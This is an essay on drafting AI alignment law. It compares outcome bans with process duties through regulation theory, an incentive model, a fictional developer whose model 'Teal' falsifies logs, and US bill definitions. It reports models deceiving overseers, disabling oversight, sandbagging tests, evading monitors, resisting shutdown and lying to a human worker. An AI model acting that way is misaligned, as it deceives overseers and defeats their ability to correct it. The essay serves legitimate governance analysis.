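# Outcome Prohibitions and Process Duties as Ways to Write an AI Alignment Requirement

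## The four ways of writing an alignment requirement

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals and keeps to the limits that its developers and overseers intend, and misaligned if it does not. An overseer is a person or body entitled to monitor, correct or stop the system, such as the company that built it or a government regulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists false information, concealed actions and resistance to shutdown among the possible results of misalignment.

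Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it, because developers cannot fully predict what behaviour their training will produce. Sometimes they reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. In other cases a model learns something unintended from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

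Legislators have started writing rules for the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as a law that lets these companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. At that time, the developer Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The wording of such laws, including how they should treat alignment, is therefore still open.

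### Why "AI systems shall be aligned" is not enough

A one-line statute might read "AI systems shall be aligned". It would be a performance standard, a rule that sets a result and leaves the means to the regulated firm. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), drawing on a 1980 work by Hemenway, divides such a standard into three parts: a requirement, which states the quality the regulator wants; a criterion, usually a number; and a test, the method of checking. A rule on car exhaust might call for clean exhaust, set a limit in grams per mile and name a laboratory procedure. The paper also reports a joke from the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." Like that standard, the alignment statute has a requirement but no criterion or test.

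The statute does not specify whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on context. A model that refuses a customer's request because its developer trained it to refuse is aligned with the developer but not with the customer. The statute also sets no acceptable failure rate, so one false report in a thousand tasks might be a breach or a very good record.

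Vagueness alone would not make the rule unworkable. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) compares two rules for controlling vegetation beside a railway. The tight rule requires the vegetation to stay at least three feet from the track, while the loose one requires that it not become a fire hazard or block the view. Applying the loose rule takes a regulator's judgement, but an inspector can still check compliance by looking at the vegetation along the track.

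An inspector cannot examine alignment in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it an open scientific problem and notes that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how a model behaves. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. Their conclusion covers only claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective". They think behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain capability. A drafter who wants a checkable rule therefore has to replace "aligned" with something that produces evidence an inspector can check.

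### Four designs

An alignment requirement can be written in four ways, illustrated below with example sentences. The examples are the author's own, not taken from any statute or bill, and real legal wording is longer and varies a good deal.

A behavioural prohibition names something an AI system must not do.

> *Specimen:* An AI model shall not cause an overseer to hold a false belief about the model's actions, and the developer of a model that does so is liable to a penalty.

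Campaigns for "red lines" in AI usually propose requirements of this form. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meetings, lists five, covering unapproved self-copying or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI site, cites models that deceived or resisted shutdown as a reason to make such lines enforceable.

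Under the IDAIS wording, no system should *take actions* of a certain kind to seek power, and no system should *be able to* copy itself or deceive. A drafter would have to settle whether to ban the action or the ability, because a developer could breach a ban on the ability before its model had done anything.

A documented alignment assessment is a written record of how the developer tested a model for misaligned behaviour and what it found.

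> *Example:* Before releasing a model, the developer shall test whether it deceives overseers or resists shutdown, and shall publish the methods and results.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests a duty similar in form to the specimen. Developers and deployers would have to test their systems before release, monitor them afterwards and report the results publicly, with independent third parties taking part. The paper uses "alignment" to mean conformity with the law, which is a different property. Under the specimen, a developer who finds deception, publishes the finding and releases the model anyway has complied, because only a missing test or record would be a breach.

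A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers usually build one by breaking a main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

> *Specimen:* A developer shall not release a model until the regulator has accepted the developer's safety case for that release.

Under this kind of requirement, a bad test result matters because the argument must still hold in light of it. The drawback is that the regulator needs someone who can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

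A capability-triggered duty makes a safeguard due once a model turns out to have a specified ability.

> *Example:* Within 14 days of finding that a model can copy itself to outside computers without human help, the developer shall secure the model's weights against removal.

(The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The duty depends entirely on the finding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. It adds that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which makes it hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold.

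Legislators can combine the four ways. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft would require testing, disclosure and independent evaluation, which all fall under documented assessment. It would also let a federal judge suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than US$1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, if the risk comes from one of a few sources, including the model evading its developer's controls. Like a prohibition, this power concerns a behaviour, but a judge could use it on the basis of a prediction alone. Regulators in older fields also combine designs. Coglianese and colleagues note that US railway regulators set a crash performance standard for passenger cars and also prescribe a fixed protocol for inspecting trains.

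### Why a ban on AI conduct is a rule about results

Law binds people and companies, not models, so "the model shall not deceive" has legal force only as a duty on somebody, most obviously the developer. The developer must ensure that the model does not deceive but can choose how, for example by retraining the model, monitoring its output, restricting what it can access or withdrawing it from sale. This makes the requirement a performance standard as Coglianese and colleagues define it, a rule that fixes the outcome and leaves the measures to the firm's discretion.

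A ban leaves the developer more freedom to choose its methods than the other three designs do, even though it sounds stricter. The other three are process duties, which require the developer to carry out and record certain steps. They largely fall under what scholars call management-based regulation, in which firms analyse their own risks, write a plan and follow it.

The freedom to choose a method may be smaller in practice. Montgomery and colleagues quote an American court's remark that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule requiring lights. Similarly, if only one technique for catching deception works, a ban on deception in effect requires developers to use it.

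How often the forbidden behaviour happens also matters. Participants in the workshop behind *Performance-Based Regulation* found performance standards easier to run where a regulator can measure performance directly, as with a continuous monitor in a smokestack. For rare catastrophes, the regulator has to predict performance instead. Behavioural prohibitions on AI include both kinds of case. False reports about completed work may be frequent enough to count if the developer keeps good logs. A model copying itself onto outside servers would be more like a reactor accident, because nobody wants to wait for failures in order to measure their rate. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* warns more generally that such rules can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

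### Three questions for an auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. For frontier AI, it adds that the auditor should be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. It also notes that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against, which matters directly for drafting. A rule is auditable if an independent person can check it and reach a supported finding of compliance or breach.

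Gaming means meeting the letter or the test of a rule while defeating its purpose. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood observed of targets in the English health service that governing by targets treats a part as if it stood for the whole, and assumes that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter. Gaming is harder to catch than plain breach because a firm that games a rule can show a clean record. An AI company's record can also mislead without anyone at the company intending it, if a model behaves better under test than in use.

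An auditor of an alignment rule may face any of three questions, and the design of the rule largely decides which.

- The event question: did the forbidden thing happen? Logs and transcripts can answer it. A single clear instance proves a yes, while a no is only as good as the logging.
- The step question: did the developer do what it had to do? Dated records and staff interviews usually settle this.
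- The adequacy question: was the step good enough? This takes expert judgement and some agreed standard to judge by.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish the step question from the adequacy question. A frontier AI framework is the document in which a developer of the most capable models states how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review examines whether the framework and its implementation can contain the risk. Companies that bring in outside reviewers tend to prefer compliance reviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to roughly annual third-party reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Homewood and colleagues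 favour compliance reviews but concede that an inaccurate one could create a false sense of security.

Outsiders may be unable to check the answer even to a well-chosen question. Seth and Sankarapu separate legal sufficiency from verification, since a company may satisfy a statute through its own attestation while outsiders cannot check the underlying claim. They examined seven governance instruments, from the EU AI Act to Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme, and found none for which independent verifiers had enough access to check every kind of claim. The ratings are their own judgement and assume the access that developers gave voluntarily in 2024 and 2025, so a law that compelled deeper access would change the result.

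### One company, four verdicts

A fictional developer, Wexcombe, illustrates the differences. It has one model, Teal, which it sells as a coding agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer) and also uses in its own research. In its frontier AI framework, Wexcombe promises to test every version of Teal for deception before release, and to lock down the weights if Teal becomes able to copy itself to outside computers.

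Before release, Wexcombe ran Teal through 500 test tasks. In four of them, Teal deleted entries from its activity log and then reported the log complete. Wexcombe published this, added a monitor that flags deletions, and submitted a safety case that relied on the monitor. The regulator accepted the safety case. In a separate test of self-copying, Teal finished two of the five stages. Three weeks after Wexcombe released the model, the company's operations staff found that Teal had altered a log during an internal job and reported it complete. The monitor had missed the change, and the staff had believed the report for a day.

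Under the specimen prohibition, Wexcombe is in breach however careful it was, because Teal caused an overseer to believe something false. Whether the four test runs were also breaches depends on whether the law excludes behaviour seen during testing (a "test carve-out"). Under the specimen assessment duty, Wexcombe has complied, because it ran the tests and published what it found.

The safety-case verdict is debatable. The monitor failed once after the regulator accepted the case, but the case could still have been sound if it claimed only that the monitor would catch most deletions. The capability-triggered duty never took effect, because Wexcombe never found that Teal could copy itself. If the five-stage test was poor, Wexcombe still complied on paper, but the weights remain unprotected.

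### Six kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the choice between these designs, and each has limits. Regulation theory identifies the conditions under which each type of rule tends to work, though Coglianese and colleagues acknowledged that few studies have measured whether performance standards outperform the alternatives. Legal texts establish who owes what to whom, but not whether anyone can check compliance. Other industries' records show how firms behaved under comparable rules over many years, but most of those firms understood their own products better than AI developers understand theirs.

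Experiments on AI models can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises experiments in which models given a goal to reach "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The incidents of 2026 happened outside planned experiments and include, as Ziosi notes, models gaining unauthorised access to external databases, but the record covers only what someone noticed and disclosed. Compliance and enforcement so far are the most direct evidence of how the rules work in practice. Because these laws are so young, an absence of penalties could mean that developers complied or that no one has yet looked.

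## What regulation theory predicts about each design

According to regulation theory, whether a government should require a specific result or require planning depends on how easily the regulator can measure the result, how similar the regulated firms are, and what a firm stands to lose by learning about its own hazards.

### Where a rule can intervene

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage they apply to. A technology-based rule applies to acting, because it prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to output, particularly the firm's effects on society, such as polluted air or injured workers. A management-based rule applies to planning and leaves the choice of controls to the firm.

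A ban on AI deception applies to the output stage, and a safety case applies to the planning stage. A documented alignment assessment is harder to assign to a stage. Coglianese and Lazer treat a disclosure rule as a simple form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers attend to the harm their firm may do. If its purpose is to inform the public, they regard disclosure as the goal itself, and the regulator must still choose how to achieve it. A statute that makes developers test for deception and publish the results could have either purpose. Capability-triggered duties cover both planning and action, since the developer's own analysis triggers a duty to take a prescribed action, such as securing the weights.

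### Two tests for choosing a rule

Coglianese and Lazer argue that any type of rule would work equally well if the government could work out, write and enforce the ideal version at no cost. In practice, the best choice depends on these costs. Performance rules suit problems where the regulator can cheaply measure the output, or something closely correlated with it. Technology rules suit industries where firms run similar operations and methods change slowly, because one prescribed method will then fit most firms. Management-based rules are most justified where neither condition holds.

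Food processing meets neither condition. US inspectors traditionally examined meat by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has to ship. Firms also differ widely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that even among juice makers, no two had the same suppliers, techniques or facilities. American regulators therefore required each firm to analyse its own process and decide where to control contamination.

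Some alignment behaviours are harder to measure than others. Checking a model's reports of completed work against its logs is routine inspection work, but self-copying is too rare to sample. Chemical safety regulators have the same difficulty with accidents, and Coglianese and Lazer note that no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. Hidden objectives are even harder to measure because, as Seth and Sankarapu concluded, behavioural tests cannot rule them out.

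When an outcome is hard to measure, regulators can sometimes measure an input instead. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, where certain inputs predict emissions so well that regulators don't need to measure the emissions directly. No input to training predicts a model's behaviour that well. Test scores are a doubtful substitute because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

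The similarity of firms is harder to judge. Coglianese and Lazer studied large industries and took the large number of firms as a sign of great variety. One American rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, and another covered more than 15,000. Frontier AI has few developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, gave models from eight companies as examples of the frontier in March 2025. All eight were building the same broad kind of product, a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to train.

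Alignment techniques are young, and a statute that prescribed the best of them could soon be prescribing an outdated one. Coglianese and Lazer count this kind of change over time as heterogeneity, along with differences between firms. Alignment therefore falls mostly where the theory favours planning duties, more because its methods change fast than because firms differ.

Coglianese and Lazer say that approving plans in advance becomes prohibitively expensive when there are far more sites than the regulator has resources to review. Their example is fish processing, where Canada approved firms' safety plans beforehand, while the poorly funded FDA checked them afterwards. A regulator supervising eight or even twenty AI developers could approve plans in advance, which is a point in favour of safety cases. The argument for leaving methods open should weaken if alignment techniques stabilise.

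Planning duties make sense because firms generally know more than the government about their own risks and how to control them. AI developers know their models better than regulators do, but less well than most firms know their products, so requiring an AI company to write down its hazards may accomplish less than requiring a meat packer to do so.

### The case for leashes, and its weak points

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this theory to AI. They define a guardrail as a fixed rule that bans a course of action or sets a required level of performance. A leash is a flexible duty on the firm to plan, monitor and correct, with people overseeing the system throughout. Under a leash, the firm would document a system's uses, goals and possible failures. The law could also require adversarial testing, give regulators access to the records and provide for outside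 audits.

Coglianese and Crum doubt that any regulator could draw fixed boundaries for AI, mainly because it is so varied. AI steers cars, recommends posts and sorts job applications, and people can put a general-purpose model to almost any use. Models also differ in design and training data, and developers keep changing both. They also think a fixed rule can miss its target. A ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from discriminating through zip codes that correlate with race, and it might prevent developers from finding the problem. Coglianese and Crum accept ordinary performance tests for narrow tools, such as an AI braking system in a car, but expect such tests to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models.

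The variety argument is weaker for an alignment statute than for AI as a whole. Such a statute would cover a few developers and a few behaviours, and "copied its own weights to an outside server" means the same thing whether the model was writing software or booking flights. Coglianese and Crum say that leashes can coexist with targeted prescriptive rules where the risk is well specified, and suggest that a law might require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves. So their disagreement with a campaign for red lines is partly about which behaviours a drafter can specify. Self-copying looks possible to specify, but deception is much harder because it depends on what somebody believed and why.

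Coglianese and Crum consider a tool that defies both its maker and the regulator, which they compare to a dog that refuses its handler's orders, but they say little about which duties would help in that case. Human supervision protects people only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong. In a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona that they describe, the person supervising a self-driving car was allegedly watching television on her phone. An AI system that can tell when it is being evaluated could mislead even an attentive supervisor.

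Planning duties in general have other known weaknesses. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may just "go through the motions" when they produce analyses, and want auditors to check the work for this reason. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm has little reason to list a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if the remedy is expensive. The expertise that justifies leaving the planning to firms also helps them hide hazards. A planning duty therefore relies on some goodwill from the firm unless an outsider can check the plan against independent data.

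The people checking compliance may be unable to judge a firm's safety process. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 US General Accounting Office report on meat plants, where the Department of Agriculture had inspectors permanently on site. The inspectors could check whether a plant followed its safety plan, but not whether the plan was any good. If a firm instead chooses and pays a private auditor, the auditor wants to keep the firm as a customer, so the regulator has to watch both. Bommasani and colleagues recommend building on industry expertise and independently verifying safety claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

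Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that planning strategies deserved more use but were unlikely to produce results reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Field studies of planning duties, which a later section covers, are better evidence of how reliable these strategies are.

### Who supplies the detail, and when

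A drafter also has to decide how much of a requirement's meaning to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, before anyone acts. A court or regulator sets the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, afterwards, when it decides a case. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, so a short law may be a rule and a long one a standard.

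On this definition, "an AI model shall not cause an overseer to hold a false belief" is closer to a standard than it looks, because someone will have to decide later whether an honest mistake counts, whether a misleading summary counts if the full log was available, and whether the model or a careless reader caused the belief. The legislature leaves that work to developers, who must guess, and to courts. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule written beforehand than a standard whose content is decided after they act.

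Legislators write a rule once, while courts and firms must interpret a standard in every case. Detailed rules therefore save effort when events are frequent and similar, as false reports by coding agents may turn out to be. Attempts at self-copying may be so rare that a detailed definition would hardly ever be used. But if the law leaves the definition to courts, a later ruling does nothing about a copy that is already running elsewhere.

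In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider a similar choice for frontier AI, between a high-level principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and a specific rule that developers must follow a named testing protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Requirements can be more or less specific, and the best level may differ from one requirement to the next. The researchers recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They expect the law to become more rule-based over time.

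Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. The most relevant here is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That may be true of an AI regulator with good staff, but it was apparently not true of the meat inspectors. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If so, developers would interpret a principle in whatever way suited them unless they were closely supervised.

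Coglianese and Lazer describe a compromise in American food regulation. The binding rule was general, and the FDA issued detailed guidance alongside it. A firm could depart from the guidance if it showed scientifically that its own method worked. An alignment statute could similarly require an adequate test for deception and leave the current protocol to guidance, which an agency can revise faster than a legislature can amend a law. But firms may come to treat the guidance as compulsory, which would remove the flexibility.

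### Why effort follows the measure

If a drafter gives up on measuring alignment as a whole and penalises only the behaviours that are easy to detect, developers will tend to neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain this effect in employment contracts where the employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality, or worn-out machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would likewise neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams test.

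A simple version of the model shows why. Let *t*₁ be the attention a developer gives to preventing false reports, which an inspector can measure, and *t*₂ the attention it gives to finding hidden objectives, which nobody can measure. Suppose that the cost depends only on total attention, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), and that each unit of *t*₁ saves the developer an amount *α* in expected penalties. The developer then maximises

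*αt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

Moving one unit of attention from *t*₂ to *t*₁ leaves the cost unchanged and adds *α* to the developer's reward, so the developer's best choice is *t*₂ = 0 for any positive *α*. If *α* is zero, the developer gains nothing from favouring either task and might divide its attention sensibly. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, for this reason, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance. More generally, they show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure.

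The model makes strong assumptions when applied to AI companies. Work on the two problems may overlap, since better logging could help with both. A developer may also worry about hidden objectives for its own reasons, such as its reputation or the safety of its internal systems, so *t*₂ would rarely fall to zero. The model still gives a reason to expect some shift of effort, and a larger shift if the penalties on the measured behaviour are heavy.

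Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer who cannot measure performance well can restrict what the worker does instead of rewarding results. They use this to explain why a salesperson on commission may have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. The equivalent in an AI statute would be to limit the systems and data a model can reach and rely less on fines for what it does with them. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer could therefore keep the people who search for hidden objectives out of product work and not tie their pay to release dates.

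### The incentive not to look

Penalties can also discourage a firm from finding out what its product does. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that decides whether to study a hazard and then whether to act on the results. The firm compares the cost of planning with the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan, along with any penalties for skipping either stage. If both stages pay for themselves, the government need not intervene. If the firm would profit from the plan but does not expect to, the government only needs to require planning. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals, requiring firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out.

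A law that forces firms to act on what they find, but does not require them to look, can discourage them from looking. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $1 million gain. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million, the expected payoff falls to minus $100,000. The firm then does not plan, and the public loses even the improvements that the firm would have made voluntarily.

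A ban on AI behaviour can have the same effect. Suppose Wexcombe, the fictional developer from the previous section, has a new model with a 0.3 chance of some banned behaviour, and the fine is $10 million. Wexcombe's own test would always find the behaviour and expose the company to the fine. Outsiders would find it only one time in ten. For simplicity, testing is free, and Wexcombe will release the model whatever happens.

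- If Wexcombe tests, its expected fine is 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.
- If it does not test, its expected fine is 0.3 × 0.1 × $10 million = $0.3 million.

Staying ignorant saves the company $2.7 million in expected fines. A larger fine increases the incentive to stay ignorant. With a $100 million fine, the company's expected fine is $30 million if it knows and $3 million if it doesn't, so ignorance saves it $27 million.

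A legislator could respond by making the test compulsory. If a missing test always brings a $5 million penalty, not testing costs $5.3 million, and Wexcombe will test. The smallest penalty that works is just over $2.7 million, or $5.4 million if the regulator notices only half of all missing tests. But Wexcombe can still choose a weak test. If the test finds the behaviour only one time in five, and outsiders catch a tenth of what it misses, the expected fine is 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × $10 million = $0.84 million. Wexcombe then complies with the law and saves more than $2 million compared with testing properly.

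Leniency can make thorough testing Wexcombe's best choice. If the law cuts the fine by 95% for behaviour that a developer finds and reports itself, a thorough test carries $0.15 million in expected fines, compared with $0.27 million for the weak test and $0.3 million for no test.

| Arrangement | Thorough test | Weak test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m fine only | $3.00m | $0.84m | $0.30m |
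| Fine plus $5m penalty for a missing test | $3.00m | $0.84m | $5.30m |
| Fine with 95% off for self-reported behaviour | $0.15m | $0.27m | $0.30m |
| Outsiders find 8 in 10, with 25% off for self-reporting | $2.25m | $2.37m | $2.40m |

In this example, leniency makes a thorough test worthwhile only if the remaining share of the fine is smaller than the chance that outsiders would have found the behaviour. The discount has to exceed 90% if outsiders find one case in ten, but only 20% if auditors with deep access find eight in ten. Better outside detection therefore lets a legislator offer much less leniency.

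Generous leniency also reduces the incentive to prevent the behaviour. If better training could cut the chance from 0.3 to 0.1, Wexcombe would save $2 million in expected fines if it tested thoroughly and faced the full fine, but only $0.1 million with the 95% discount. Testing also costs money in reality, and a thorough test that cost $0.2 million would cancel out the gain from leniency, so a drafter might want a testing duty as well. A test carve-out removes the fine for test findings altogether, which would leave Wexcombe free to release a model with a known fault unless another duty required a repair.

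Governments have used something like leniency before. According to Coglianese and Lazer, firms with environmental management systems feared that their own audit documents could be used as evidence against them, and the government tried to assure them that this would generally not happen.

### Predictions for the four designs

Regulation theory predicts that behavioural prohibitions will work best for frequent behaviours that leave a record outsiders can examine. For rare or hidden behaviours, it predicts that a heavy fine will lead developers to test less, test more narrowly or write less down, unless the law also requires testing or rewards disclosure. It also predicts that people will argue over definitions, and that developers will put more effort into the named behaviours than into unnamed ones that may be just as dangerous. If developers under a strict ban examined their models more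 thoroughly than other developers did, that would be evidence against the theory.

A duty to carry out and document assessments should produce many documents and few clear breaches. Whether it changes developers' conduct should depend on who is harmed by the faults they find. A coding agent that lies about finished work annoys paying customers, so a developer who finds this fault has a reason to fix it. A small risk that a model will escape its developer's control falls mostly on other people, so the theory predicts that some developers will record the problem and release the model anyway.

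Safety cases are more practical for AI than pre-approval would be for thousands of factories because there are few frontier developers. The success of safety cases should depend on the regulator's expertise, and a sensible early sign of that expertise would be how often the regulator sends cases back. If it accepted every case on first reading, the developers might be excellent, but the theory would give reason to suspect that the regulator could not judge their plans.

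Capability-triggered duties give developers the strongest incentive not to look for the capability, because finding it makes an expensive safeguard mandatory. If developers choose their own tests, the theory predicts weak tests, late tests and results just short of the threshold. The safeguard itself may be easier to check. Coglianese and Lazer note that an inspector can verify installed equipment, such as refrigeration, with an occasional visit, while checking routine cleanliness may require someone on site almost all the time. Securing a model's weights depends on both installed equipment and daily habits, so an inspector would need to see both.

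## How laws and bills define AI deception, shutdown resistance and self-replication

American lawmakers have begun to put AI deception and resistance to shutdown into legal language, mostly to define events that a developer must report. So far, outright bans appear mainly in campaign statements. The definitions differ on whom the model must deceive or resist, whether intent must be shown, whether behaviour during a test counts, and how much harm must result.

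Of the texts compared here, only California's SB 53 is in force. The analysis *SB 53*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), gives the bill's definitions as of 5 September 2025, and the governor signed the bill that month. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Two U.S. House bills followed in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create federal oversight of frontier developers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order AI companies to suspend or shut down their systems. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, unveiled it days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises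 alarms* (2026). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

### Events to report, not offences

Under California's SB 53, a model's deception of its developer can be a "critical safety incident". The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer breaks the law if it fails to report, but having a deceptive model is not an offence.

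The Kill Switch Act would also give companies 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The Secretary could then order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but sets no fine for the model's behaviour itself.

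The FRONTIER Act borrows California's category of critical safety incident. It would require large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to such incidents. That duty would not forbid the behaviour either.

A duty to report still discourages developers from looking for bad behaviour, though less than a fine does. The California and Kill Switch reporting deadlines both start when the company finds out, so a company with poor logs will have less to report. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, which is a mild form of leniency. But the emergency power discourages disclosure, because an honest report could lead to an order to switch off a profitable product.

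Outsiders would also struggle to check whether companies report what they should, because both SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act exempt incident reports from public-records law. From January 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature a yearly report, but its information must be anonymised and aggregated, which would not let anyone match an incident report to a company.

### Deception

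SB 53 covers deception when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its frontier developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act repeats these conditions almost word for word, while the Kill Switch Act covers "concealment of a capability, intention, or action".

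| Element | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Using deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring | Concealing a capability, intention or action |
| Target | The frontier developer | A monitoring or shutdown mechanism |
| Intention | Implied by "to subvert" | Implied by "concealment" |
| Test carve-out | Evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour | Red-teaming and all other structured testing |
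| Harm threshold | A materially higher catastrophic risk | None |

California's definition covers only deception against the developer. A lie to a customer, outside auditor or regulator does not count unless it also helps the model get around the developer's controls. The California committee described a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Even if this had happened in ordinary use rather than in a test, the lie would fall outside the definition because the worker was not the developer.

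The Kill Switch Act has the opposite gap, because its clause covers only a model that conceals something from a monitoring mechanism. When a model gives an engineer a false summary of its work while every automated monitor records the work accurately, the clause applies only if the engineer's own review counts as a monitoring mechanism.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to the ordinary meaning of deception. According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's category of "adverse AI incident" includes "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators or hiding true capabilities. The category also covers very different events, including major harm to civil liberties or labour markets.

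Under the 2024 consensus statement on red lines from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, an AI system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross one of the other red lines. This line is narrow, so an AI agent that lied about finished work would not cross it.

Neither SB 53 nor the two House bills specify how to establish what a model intended. "To subvert" implies a purpose, and "concealment" implies that the model had the information it hid. The Kill Switch Act lists an "intention" among the things a model can conceal. An investigator would have to infer the model's intentions and knowledge from its actions and any reasoning it wrote down.

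SB 53's rules on deception are easier to apply when the deceiver is human. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A court can question the employee who wrote the statement and read the emails that led up to it. Questioning a model about its motives only produces another statement from the model whose honesty is in doubt.

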